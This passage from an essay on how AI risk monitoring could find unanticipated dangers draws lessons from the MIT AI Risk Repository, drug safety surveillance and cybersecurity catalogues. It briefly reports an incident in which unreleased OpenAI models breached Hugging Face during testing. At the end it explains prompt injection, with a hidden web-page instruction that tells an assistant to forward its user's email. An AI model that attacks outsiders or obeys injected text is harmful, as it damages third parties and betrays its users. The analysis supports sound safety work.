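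A search for untested abilities has no clear end point, but a budget can deal with most of this practical problem. A company could fix the hours, computing power and range of expertise in advance and publish them with the findings, so readers would know whether testing lasted an afternoon or three months. Testers could also record how often they were still finding new things when they stopped. If half of the surprises came in the last week, they stopped too early. Statisticians have more formal stopping rules for such searches, but even a simple record would be better than only stating that testing took place.

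An open-ended test arguably does not need a pass mark, because its main product is a better list of abilities to test for. Suppose testers notice that a model can work out where a stranger lives from the background of a photograph. They would then write a test for this ability, set a threshold and run the test on later models. The release decision would still depend on a fixed test, but nobody would have written that test without the open-ended exercise.

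This reply is persuasive for later models but weaker for the one being tested. If testers discover an unexpected ability a week before release, the company has no threshold to apply and strong commercial reasons to go ahead. A rule could cover this situation without defining what counts as dangerous. It would require a named person outside the product team to respond in writing, before release, to each finding the testers consider serious, either accepting it as a reason to delay or explaining why not. OpenAI's 2023 procedure came close to this by calling for a written case for each new category, with evidence on both sides.

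## Can a risk registry list a danger nobody has described?

A company that wants to test for dangers outside its own framework can consult a much longer list, the MIT AI Risk Repository. But a danger can appear there only after someone has described it in a particular kind of published document.

### A list made from other lists

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched the academic database Scopus and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024 for English-language documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "risk" or "harm", and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". The search and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and moves promising records up the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row, and they never looked at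 9,343 records. This is a normal way to save time, but software that learns from documents already judged relevant may rank an unusual one low.

The first version drew on 43 documents: 21 from the search, 13 from citations and nine from expert suggestions. The researchers copied out 777 risks in their original wording, with page numbers. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The older figure of 65 frameworks excludes nine that the staff added in December 2025.

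The researchers included only documents that proposed a broad classification of risks. They excluded commentaries, book chapters, and papers about a single category of risk, industry or place. These rules kept the work manageable, but new dangers often appear first in the kinds of papers they excluded. A psychiatrist's article suggesting that chatbots might bring on delusions would not have qualified. The staff have since added frameworks about robots and about groups of interacting AI systems, so they seem to have relaxed the rules. But a danger still has to appear in somebody's classification before it can enter the repository.

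Combining the lists is still worthwhile. The most complete of the first 43 documents covered 16 of the 23 subdomains the repository had at the time, and the average document covered about seven. Anyone who relied on a single document would probably have missed dangers that other specialists already knew about.

### How the seventh domain appeared

Slattery and colleagues built their taxonomies using "best fit framework synthesis". In this method, researchers choose the published taxonomy that best suits their material, sort items into it, and change it where items do not fit. Slattery's team based the domain taxonomy on six areas of risk from language models that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind had published in 2022.

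One researcher tried to sort 100 risks into the six areas. The most common risks that didn't fit were failures, limitations and security weaknesses of AI systems, so the researchers created a seventh area for AI capability and safety and grouped security weaknesses with privacy. After sorting another 100 risks, they added a subdomain for the welfare and rights of AI systems. After the remaining 577, they separated AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals from those that merely have dangerous capabilities.

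The new domain, now called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", ended up with 24% of the 777 risks, more than any of the original six. If the researchers had kept the list fixed, they would have had to put nearly a quarter of the database in unsuitable categories. The method can therefore create large new categories.

But the seventh domain was new only relative to the taxonomy they had started from. Weidinger and colleagues had written about language models, whereas many of the other documents covered AI in general, and in 2016 one had already classified the ways AI could become dangerous. Synthesis can reveal a danger that several groups have described and a popular taxonomy omits, but not one that all the sources have missed. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository probably shares its sources' oversights.

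It also works only if someone studies the items that do not fit. By April 2025 the repository held 1,612 risks, and the researchers had placed 1,409 of them in a domain. Many of the other 203 are probably vague entries rather than new kinds of danger. When the researchers applied their causal taxonomy to the same 1,612 entries, they set aside 135 for lack of information and 87 for not meeting the definition of a risk.

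The same version added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines these as risks from interactions between AI systems, including conflict, collusion and cascading failures. The new subdomain fits the booking assistants that fill a city's clinics better than "lack of capability or robustness" or any other subdomain does.

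### Thirty-three months from event to entry

A danger revealed by an event usually reaches the MIT AI Risk Repository in four steps: the event happens, someone writes a paper about it, someone includes it in a framework, and the repository's staff add that framework. The harm that Li and colleagues called "overburdening ecosystems" shows roughly how long this can take. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions after a flood of AI-generated stories. Li and colleagues published their paper in 2025. On 4 December 2025, the repository announced the addition of their framework, about 33 months after the magazine closed submissions.

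At least 22 of those months passed before Li and colleagues published, and at most 11 passed afterwards. In this case one publication served as both paper and framework, so a danger that needed two separate publications could take longer.

The time taken by the last step varies a lot. A framework on multi-agent risks, published in 2025, was in the repository by April of that year. A UK government paper from 2023 was not added until December 2025, nor was a 2024 taxonomy that the research organisation MITRE had based on 135 chatbot incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's staff said in *Repository Updates* (2024) that they intended to share an update every quarter in 2025, but the version history lists only two new versions that year, in April and December. Quarterly releases would have saved some months but would not have shortened most of the delay, which was the wait for somebody to put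 the magazines' problem into a framework.

### Dangers listed in advance

The delay matters less when people predict a danger. Weidinger and colleagues listed 20 risks, 10 already observed in language models and 10 they anticipated, including fraud, help with cyberattacks, and unsafe reliance on systems that seem human. Those three have since become real problems, so a registry can list a danger years before it occurs.

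Predictions can also be too vague to help. The anticipated list included "undermining creative economies", which might cover the flood of submissions to magazines, but an editor who read that phrase in 2022 would hardly have known to prepare for thousands of machine-written stories.

A listed danger can also get little attention. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the MIT repository with real incidents and with model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share of incidents, but both researchers and developers gave them relatively little space. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. This suggests that people who study or build AI find it hard to anticipate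 what other people will do with it. The researchers' worries may still be justified, because databases built from news reports record gradual harm to society poorly.

Developers may be the first to notice some dangers, but few write them down. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, and about 85% of these sections contained nothing substantive. In most cases the developer had not filled in the template.

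### Looking for weak signals

Horizon scanning is an organised search for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may matter later. Conservationists took it up after biofuels caught them unprepared. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar policies. According to The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, although they might have foreseen them if they had been looking. Conservationists carried out their first global scan in 2009 and have repeated it every year.

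In a typical horizon scan, participants ask their colleagues for topics, score them separately, discuss them and score them again. The panel for *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* (2024) began with 96 topics and kept 15, including low-emission cement and extracting rare earths from seaweed.

After ten years, the organisers reviewed the 15 topics from the first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. A success rate of 11 in 15 is impressive for ten-year forecasts, even allowing for the organisers having judged their own work, but it measures precision. To estimate recall, someone would have to list the decade's important surprises in conservation and count how many were missing from the scan.

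The organisers were also looking for issues that were poorly known, which is easier than finding issues that nobody knows about. Some scientists were already studying microplastics in 2009, for example. Horizon scanning is therefore best at shortening the time between when someone first observes a problem and when it gets wider attention. For AI, this could remove much of the wait for a framework. But the scoring may work against the strangest topics, since a problem that only one participant understands is unlikely to get many votes. Publishing all 96 topics would be an easy remedy.

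Structured expert elicitation uses similar steps to produce estimates. Experts answer the same questions separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own before the organisers combine them. The separate first round keeps a senior person's opinion from dominating. In a simpler survey, the MIT AI Risk Repository's staff asked experts to rank its risks and to say who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The answers help to set priorities among listed risks, but finding an unlisted one would require an open question about what is missing.

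### Writing the catastrophe first

For each risk in the UK government's National Risk Register, officials and experts describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and assess its likelihood and impact. For years before covid-19, they ranked pandemic influenza among the country's most serious risks. They had anticipated a pandemic, but their scenario for a new infectious disease was far milder than covid-19.

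In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose making scenario writing a routine part of AI risk analysis. They divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Scenario writing is meant to move events out of the last group before they happen, and to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

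One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and what action would have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with the record of real events, publishes the result and commissions another story. The model for this process is a US government exercise in which insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction.

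Suppose the underwriters expect an event λ times a year, with an average loss of ξ. The expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who studies only past events might still think of the scenario, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate will differ from the underwriters' by

bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

An event expected once in 50 years that would cost $10 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. If π is 0.25, the analyst accounts for only a quarter of that loss, a bias of −$150 million. Carpenter and colleagues add up this bias over all the imagined scenarios.

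The formula gives a clear reason to write scenarios, but it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates. If those estimates are badly wrong, the measured "bias" may be wrong too. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that estimates of an imagined catastrophe cannot be checked against reality, and they allow for random errors that average out to zero. But real underwriters who had all read the same frightening story might err in the same direction. The comparison leaves out events that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate may become overconfident about what remains. Their method also excludes slowly building risks by design, so it would not suit delusions linked to chatbots.

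The paper's examples are not very novel either. Besides the Atlanta bomb, Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Both stories add detail to dangers governments already worry about. The paper opens with Frederik Pohl's remark that good science fiction should predict the traffic jam rather than the car. The traffic jam is harder to predict, and the booking assistants are a problem of this sort. If a team asked what would happen at a clinic when half its patients had such an assistant, a receptionist could probably work out the answer in an afternoon. But the team would first have to think of clinics, out of all the services people book.

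### A category for everything

Registry staff could guarantee a place for every danger by making the categories wide enough. The categories in the MIT repository's causal taxonomy are already that wide. Its three questions, about cause, intent and timing, each have three possible answers, including "other", so the 27 combinations cover any risk that anyone could describe.

The booking problem would be classified as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment, like 15% of the risks in the April 2025 version. That description would not help anyone find the problem. "Multi-agent risks" is narrower and would at least give people a reason to test several assistants together. A clinic would know what to check if an entry read "assistants reserve several appointments and cancel the spare ones late", but only someone who had already thought of the problem could write that entry.

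Broad categories may be more useful as prompts for scenario writers, who could start with the combinations that have few entries. Fewer than 2% of the risks in the April 2025 version involved an AI that intentionally causes harm before deployment, where "intentionally" means as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models probably belongs in that group. This combination is easy to pick in hindsight, and many others may have few entries because they leave little room for harm. Still, a team that had spent a day in 2025 asking what a model might do to outsiders while being tested could plausibly have described something like the breach a year before it happened.

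## How does drug safety find side effects that have no name?

Drug regulators cannot anticipate every way a medicine might harm someone, so they also collect reports from doctors who notice something wrong. Britain and other countries set up reporting systems in the 1960s, after thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects. These systems have since helped uncover harms that no existing category described, which took four years in one case and a few weeks in another.

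### From a suspicion to a code

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964, relies on spontaneous reporting. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient sends in a report, without having to prove the link. Dentists, pharmacists and coroners report too, according to the Committee on Safety of Medicines' *Guidance on Interpretation of Yellow Card Data*.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs* (1982), a report to the US Congress, reproduces the form that British doctors then used to report drug reactions. The form has a blank space for the reaction, so doctors did not have to choose from a list. The instructions asked for all reactions to new drugs, and for "totally unexpected or unexplained events" that a drug might have caused. They also told doctors to report even if some details were missing. California's form for AI incidents,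 by contrast, asks people to explain why an event qualifies.

Most reactions still go unreported. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* estimates that British reporters send in 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of the rest. Simple reminders can help. In 1976 the scheme's organisers put a yellow slip into doctors' prescription pads, and reporting rose sharply and stayed higher.

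Coders then translate each doctor's words into terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which has more than 80,000 terms on five levels. The lowest level holds the many phrases that reporters use. Analysts usually count the "preferred terms" on the next level, each of which stands for one medical concept. The three higher levels group these terms under progressively broader headings, up to whole body systems.

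Coders do not always choose the same term for the same illness. Freppel, Benis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*, studied disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. They used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects, which held more than 38 million reports by March 2024. A standard search for these disorders covers 83 preferred terms. For the heart drug amiodarone, 31% of the codes were "interstitial lung disease", 27% were "pulmonary fibrosis" and 12% were "pulmonary toxicity". Coding also differed between countries, and a new term, "immune-mediated lung disease", came into use after 2019.

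Some of this variety reflects real differences between patients. But anyone who searches for a single term will miss most of the cases, and one term may become more common only because coders have stopped using another. Freppel and colleagues reviewed 22 published studies of drugs and lung disease, and none of them discussed how changes in MedDRA coding might have affected the results.

### Comparing shares of reports

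No agency has enough staff to study millions of reports one by one. Most therefore use disproportionality analysis to decide what to read first. Analysts check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). The letters in this made-up example match those in the formula:

| | This reaction | Other reactions | All reports |
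|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 10 (a) | 990 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 100 (c) | 98,900 (d) | 99,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (10 / 1,000) / (100 / 99,000) = 9.9

The reaction accounts for 1% of the drug's reports but only about 0.1% of reports for other drugs, and a ratio this high would normally lead to an investigation. If coders had spread the same 10 cases evenly over five terms, each term would have two reports, below the usual minimum of three.

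Analysts can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people take the drug, which is useful when no reliable figure exists. General under-reporting also distorts the ratio less than one might expect. If doctors reported half as many cases of everything, both shares would stay the same and so would the ratio, although five cases are weaker evidence than ten.

Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. A news story about one side effect can prompt doctors to report only that effect. A heavily reported product can also distort the comparison for other drugs. By June 2022, COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 14% of all reports in EudraVigilance, the EU's database. A reaction that is common in those reports raises the comparison figure and may hide the same reaction to another drug.

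The European Medicines Agency (EMA) therefore doesn't rely on ratios alone. *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Durand, Dogné and colleagues, 2023) explains that EMA staff also look at deaths and certain grave conditions. This way, they may notice an unusual case before there are enough similar ones to produce a high ratio.

### Practolol and the specialists

Practolol, a heart drug, was sold in Britain as Eraldin from June 1970. Hansard (1976), the record of British parliamentary debates, includes a minister's account of how doctors discovered its side effects. In 1974, specialists treating severe eye and skin problems realised that nearly all the patients with certain unfamiliar symptoms had taken the drug. A letter in the British Medical Journal described the combination that June, and the manufacturer, ICI, sent doctors a warning in July.

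In December 1974, doctors reported in the Lancet that patients on the drug practolol were developing sclerosing peritonitis, a thickening of the abdominal lining that can block the gut. Wright (1975), in *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*, then described 27 patients with eye damage, some of whom also had rashes, ulcers in the nose, peritonitis or damaged hearing. Three had lost much of their sight. Wright called the condition the oculomucocutaneous syndrome, after the eyes, mucous membranes and skin. ICI withdrew the drug from general sale in the second half of 1975.

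The Yellow Card scheme already held some reports when the specialists made the connection. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that the earlier reports "were not of a nature to cause serious concern", but he or she did not say how many there were. The 1976 account says only that the number was low when ICI sent its first warning.

Reports multiplied once doctors knew what to look for. The scheme received 460 in 1974, and the total had reached 2,185 by November 1978. According to Hansard (1978), most of these suspected reactions had occurred before or during 1974, so at least several hundred patients must have had symptoms by the end of that year that had not yet been reported. Their doctors had presumably treated them for dry eyes or a rash, which have many ordinary causes. Two reports published in 1973 had described an illness resembling lupus in patients on practolol, so doctors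 had a category that nearly fit a year before the correct one was available.

The specialists had an advantage over the scheme's staff because general practitioners referred the worst cases to them. An eye hospital might see twenty patients with an odd eye complaint where a general practitioner might see one. The specialists could also examine the patients and so tell that these dry eyes were different from the usual kind.

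Better testing would probably not have found the problem. A long-term animal study was under way when the side effects were discovered. The researchers examined the animals' eyes and skin very carefully and found nothing, even though they now knew what to look for.

Part of the delay was also unavoidable. *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction* (Mann, 2007) studied the Yellow Card reports of 201 patients with sclerosing peritonitis. On average, the illness began 201 weeks after the patient started taking the drug, almost as long as practolol had been on the market when the first letter appeared. Mann concludes that the scheme could detect even such a slow reaction. This seems generous, since most of the practolol reports arrived after clinicians published the link.

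After practolol, British experts proposed recording every medical event in patients who took a new drug, whether or not a doctor suspected the drug. A doctor would report even a broken leg, for example, because the drug might have contributed to it by making the patient dizzy. The Office of Technology Assessment describes several such schemes, most of which sent questionnaires to the doctors who had prescribed the drug. Because the organisers know how many patients they are following, they can calculate how often each event occurs. But most of the events have nothing to do with the drug, and the schemes cover too few patients to find very rare reactions.

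Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that, as with practolol, the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report, in which a doctor described one or a few cases. Venning (1982) had earlier suggested that following up every first alert of a serious reaction might reduce delays, but warned that investigators would have to consider how many would be false alarms.

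### Clots in people with too few platelets

EU regulators approved AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 29 January 2021. The vaccine uses a modified adenovirus, and in rare cases it causes thrombosis with thrombocytopenia, meaning blood clots together with a low platelet count. Platelets help blood to clot, so doctors usually expect a patient with too few of them to bleed. EMA's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) and Durand and colleagues together give a nearly day-by-day account of the discovery:

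| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria suspended one batch after reports of clots, one of them fatal |
| 8 March | An analysis of clots of all kinds found no increase after vaccination |
| 11 March | Denmark stopped using the vaccine while it investigated |
| 13 March | Norway reported three people aged 30 to 49 with low platelet counts and clots in the veins that drain the brain, 7 to 10 days after vaccination |
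| 15 March | Germany's vaccine regulator described seven people with clots and low platelet counts, and found more clots in the brain's veins than expected |
| 24 March | By this date, the EMA had updated the product information and warned doctors and the public |
| 29 March | Outside experts met, and the EMA considered a causal link plausible from then on |
| September | MedDRA gained a term for the syndrome |

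The first explanation was a bad batch, but within two days the EMA judged that unlikely. The first statistical test was also misleading, because it covered clots of every kind. When staff searched EudraVigilance on 11 March, they found 269 reports of clots in patients with a median age of 70, which looked much like the ordinary pattern of clots in older people. The EMA went ahead with a full investigation anyway, partly because countries had begun to suspend the vaccine and partly because trials of another adenovirus vaccine had shown slightly more clots than expected.

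A rough calculation explains why the narrower category worked better. By 11 March, people in the EU and its closest neighbours had received about 5.5 million doses. The number of cases that would occur by chance is roughly

expected cases = people × yearly rate × (days of follow-up / 365)

Common clots in the legs and lungs affect very roughly one adult in 1,000 each year, so about 210 of these people would have one within 14 days of vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. That number would vary by chance by about 15 either way, so ten extra cases would not stand out. Clots in the brain's veins are far rarer. The EMA cites estimates of 2 to about 16 cases per million people a year, which means 0.4 to 3.4 expected cases among the same people over 14 days. Even at the upper end, ten extra cases would be about three times the expected number.

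The rarer category already existed, but someone had to think of using it. Doctors in Norway and Germany provided the reason when they noticed that the patients were young and had low platelet counts and clots in an unusual place. The syndrome also resembled a known reaction to heparin, a blood-thinning drug, so blood specialists had a good idea of what to test for.

Before the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, experts had listed the adverse events that regulators should watch for most closely, but the list did not help here because it did not include clots combined with low platelet counts. It did include myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that later turned out to be a side effect of other COVID-19 vaccines, and researchers had already calculated how often myocarditis occurs without vaccination. Similarly, in 2009, a flu vaccine was followed by cases of narcolepsy, which was missing from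 that year's list because researchers had never linked it to any vaccine.

Regulators were much faster in 2021 than in 1974, but they had an easier problem. Millions of people received the vaccine within weeks, symptoms usually began within three weeks, and doctors were watching closely for side effects. A syndrome that took four years to appear in patients taking a routine heart drug would still be hard to find quickly.

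### Writing a definition before the facts are in

Once doctors suspected a new syndrome, researchers needed to agree on what counted as a case. *Updated Proposed Brighton Collaboration process for developing a standard case definition* (Chen and Black, 2021) describes how an international group of vaccine safety experts wrote an interim definition at a meeting on 6 April 2021 and by email over the following days. They planned to revise it as evidence came in. The definition has three levels of certainty, so a clinic without a scanner can still report a possible case.

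The group defined the condition without assuming that vaccines caused it. Other doctors were already calling it "vaccine-induced", but the group chose the name "thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome", which describes only what doctors can observe. The group also left vaccination out of the criteria, so researchers could find all the cases first and then check whether the syndrome was more common in vaccinated people.

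Early definitions often need changing. Chen and Black note that US officials wrote a definition of AIDS in 1981 and revised it in 1985, 1987 and 1993. They also note that China changed its definition of COVID-19 seven times between mid-January and the end of March 2020. But if officials had waited for a final definition, doctors would have had nothing to use when they most needed it.

Getting a term into MedDRA takes longer. An organisation that uses the dictionary can propose a term to the body that maintains it. Medical reviewers there check whether an existing term covers the concept, accept or reject the proposal, and decide where an accepted term belongs in the hierarchy. New versions come out every six months. The vaccine syndrome received its term about six months after Austria's alert, which is quick compared with AI risk registries but slow for an emergency.

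In the meantime, EMA staff had to search for reports that contained both a term for clots and a term for low platelets. Up to 30 or 40% of the reports they found did not describe the syndrome. The search also missed an unknown number of patients whose low platelet count appeared only in the doctor's notes or test results. Durand and colleagues point out that the new MedDRA term did not solve this problem for earlier reports, because coders could apply it only to new ones.

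### Finding groups without a shared term

The vaccine syndrome was a new combination of familiar problems, so existing terms could describe each case. Durand and colleagues conclude that regulators need more research on methods that find groups of similar reports, such as cluster analysis.

*Consensus clustering for case series identification and adverse event profiles in pharmacovigilance* (Norén, Meldau and Chandler, 2021) tests one such method, vigiGroup, on reports about three randomly chosen drugs. The software groups reports by the combination of all the terms in each one. Because a single run can produce accidental groups, it repeats the analysis many times and keeps together the pairs of reports that repeatedly end up in the same group.

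Norén and colleagues checked whether the groups were stable and whether they made medical sense. They measured stability with the adjusted Rand index, which shows how closely two groupings of the reports match after allowing for chance. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance. The scores were between 0.80 and 0.92.

Reviewers checked whether the groups made sense using a test called intruder detection. In this kind of test, a reviewer typically sees several members of one group and one outsider, and tries to pick out the outsider. If the group's members have nothing in common, the reviewer can only guess. Reviewers identified the outsider 86 to 94% of the time, so the groups clearly had something medical in common.

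These are good results, but a method can produce stable, sensible groups that contain only known side effects. A backtest would be more informative. Analysts could give the software only the vaccine reports that had arrived by each day in early March 2021 and see whether clots and low platelet counts formed a group before Norway's alert on 13 March.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish organisation that runs VigiBase, has also applied cluster analysis to reports about vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV). It found groups of patients who had headache and dizziness together with fatigue or fainting, often without a diagnosis that tied the symptoms together. A search for a particular diagnosis would have missed these patients. However, an EMA review in 2015 had found that the evidence did not support a causal link between the vaccines and the two syndromes suspected at the time.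 Cluster analysis can show that many reports are alike, but it cannot show that a vaccine caused the symptoms, because unvaccinated teenagers also get headaches and faint.

A newer approach keeps the separate terms but lets evidence about one count partly towards another. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, start from the information component (IC), which is another measure of disproportionality:

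IC = log₂(observed reports / expected reports)

An IC of 0 means that a reaction appears as often as expected, and an IC of 2 means four times as often. The software scores how similar each pair of MedDRA terms is, from 0 to 1, based on where the terms sit in medical dictionaries. It then makes a starting estimate of a term's IC from the ICs of similar terms, giving more weight to closer terms and more precise ICs.

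Suppose a drug has only two reports of swollen eyelids. A closely related term with a similarity of 0.9 has an IC of 2, while a less related one with a similarity of 0.6 has an IC of 0. If both figures are equally precise, a simplified version of the starting estimate is

(0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 0) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 1.2

This means about 2.3 times as many reports as expected. The software combines the estimate with the two actual reports. It also allows for the related terms being a poor guide, and relies on them less when none is very similar.

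Haguinet and colleagues ran a backtest on 69 drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016. They checked whether each method would have flagged a reaction before it appeared on the drug's label. The standard method flagged 50.1% of these reactions in time. Borrowing information from similar terms raised that to 57.0% and flagged reactions more than five months earlier on average. The gain was largest for reactions with three reports or fewer, where recall rose from 10.9% to 26.0%.

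Precision fell slightly overall, from 16.1% to 14.5%, so about one alert in seven was correct by this measure. Drug safety staff evidently accept many false alarms, because missing a dangerous reaction is much worse than reading a few extra reports. The backtest could not measure how well the method finds an unnamed syndrome, since every reaction in it already had a MedDRA term. The backtest is better evidence that borrowing helps when coders have split a known kind of reaction among several terms.

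### Reactions that are missing from the label

US law prioritizes new kinds of drug reactions without listing them. A drug company must report a reaction within 15 days if it is serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include those that cause death, threaten life, or lead to hospital admission, lasting disability or birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if it isn't on the product's current label, or is listed there only in a milder or less specific form. For example, if the label lists only changes in liver tests, liver failure is unexpected. Companies can put most other reactions in periodic reports.

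The rule works because every drug has a label. A company's staff only need to decide whether a reaction is on the label, not whether it is new to medicine, and inspectors can check their answer later. As reactions are added to the label, the rule automatically narrows to those not yet listed.

The EU requires companies and national authorities to submit all reports of serious reactions within 15 days, whether or not the reaction is on the label. This avoids arguments about what counts as unexpected, but it means the deadline doesn't help staff pick out unfamiliar reactions. British guidance calls for reports about an established medicine if the reaction is serious *or* unexpected, so even a mild reaction qualifies if it is unfamiliar.

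A rule for reporting AI incidents could cover only events that are both serious and unexpected, or it could cover events that are either. The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed by mistake in 2026 did little harm, so the first rule would not have covered them, but the second would have. The second rule would also produce many more reports, some of them trivial.

AI developers would first need something like a drug label. The model card is the obvious candidate, but few developers write anything substantive there about risks. If a label lists no risks, every failure is unexpected and the rule gives none of them priority. A company could also warn that its model "may behave in unintended ways", which is so vague that no failure would count as unexpected. The US rule deals with this by treating a reaction as unexpected if it is more specific than the one on the label, and a rule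 for AI would need the same provision.

### How well do these methods suit AI?

Some of these practices would transfer easily. AI incident databases could ask for events that surprised the reporter and publish interim definitions before experts agree on the details. For example, the term "AI psychosis" assumes both a cause and a diagnosis, but a definition of delusions linked to chatbots could follow the vaccine group's approach by describing the symptoms and leaving chatbot use out of the criteria. Researchers could then compare people who use chatbots heavily with people who don't.

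The biggest difference between drug safety and AI monitoring is probably who reports the harm. Doctors learn to ask what a patient is taking, and they can usually check the answer against a prescription. They also refer difficult cases to specialists, which is how the practolol cases came together. People harmed by AI have no equivalent specialist to go to, and they may not know that AI was involved. When booking assistants filled the city's clinics, the patients who could not get appointments had not used an assistant themselves, so asking about their own use of AI would not have revealed the cause.

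Medical products are also easier to identify than AI models. A pill has a name, a dose and a fixed composition, and a vaccine has a batch number, which is why the EMA could rule out a bad batch so quickly. An AI model can change while its name stays the same, and its behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and any stored information about the user, so two reports about the same chatbot, three months apart, may describe different products.

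This makes disproportionality analysis harder to apply, and the method has another weakness that matters more for AI. If delusions make up 1% of reports about one chatbot and 1% of reports about every other chatbot, the proportional reporting ratio is 1 and no alert follows, however serious the problem is. Drug databases partly avoid this because they compare a heart drug with antibiotics, vaccines and everything else. An AI database would likewise need to include products as different as cars and cameras. It would also need far more reports than the AI Incident Database, which is tiny compared with VigiBase.

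Human biology changes slowly. Practolol would damage eyes today much as it did in 1974, so a good description of the syndrome is still useful. But a developer can remove a chatbot's harmful behavior in an update, and the next model may have a different one. A method that needs a year of reports might therefore identify a problem that no longer exists.

AI investigators have some advantages over drug safety investigators. Doctors could not ethically give practolol to healthy people to confirm that it caused the damage, but a developer that has kept the old model and the records can run the same conversation a thousand times. Software can also apply a new category to every old incident report, which MedDRA's coders did not do for the vaccine syndrome. However, outsiders usually have neither the conversations nor the old model, so the people best able to confirm a suspicion often work for the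 company that would be held responsible for the harm.

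## How does cybersecurity detect attacks outside its catalogues?

Computer security resembles AI monitoring more than medicine does, because software changes with every update and outsiders often find its flaws. Security specialists keep two public catalogues of what they already know, and have spent decades trying to detect attacks that neither describes.

### A catalogue of flaws and a catalogue of kinds

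Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the software's maker or to another organisation that can issue CVE numbers. That organisation gives the flaw a number, such as CVE-2024-3303, and publishes a short description. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the nonprofit MITRE maintains, lists kinds of flaw, from broad classes such as "command injection" to narrow variants. Most CVE records carry a CWE label, so CVE works like an incident database and CWE like its taxonomy.

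A flaw can get a CVE number before anyone knows what kind of flaw it is. Its finder describes it in ordinary words, everyone who discusses or fixes it uses the same number, and analysts can correct its category later.

The labels are much less dependable than the numbers. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) used software to compare the labels of 15,556 flaws with the faulty code and its repair. The label matched exactly in 49.7% of cases and was a defensible alternative in another 31.4%. It contradicted the evidence in 3.6%, or 564 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 434 of these as errors. The software chose the right label for only 85 of 100 test cases, so it probably caused some of the other mismatches.

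Labellers often named a flaw's consequence instead of its cause. In one case, a program reused a number that its encryption method must never repeat, which could expose a secret key. Labellers recorded this as "exposure of sensitive information", so anyone searching for the encryption mistake would have missed the case. The 434 labelling errors needed 384 different corrections, so a few simple rules would not fix them.

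### Prompt injection before it had a category

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the text it works on as one stream of words. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that text, and the model may follow them as if they came from the developer. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward its user's email.

The security company Preamble privately reported the flaw in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026). According to Wikipedia, Preamble called it "command injection" in the report, which was already a CWE category. The public learned of the flaw that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. Selvi (2022) gives the same sequence of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*. A day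 after Goodside's post, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, modelling it on SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a box meant for a username.

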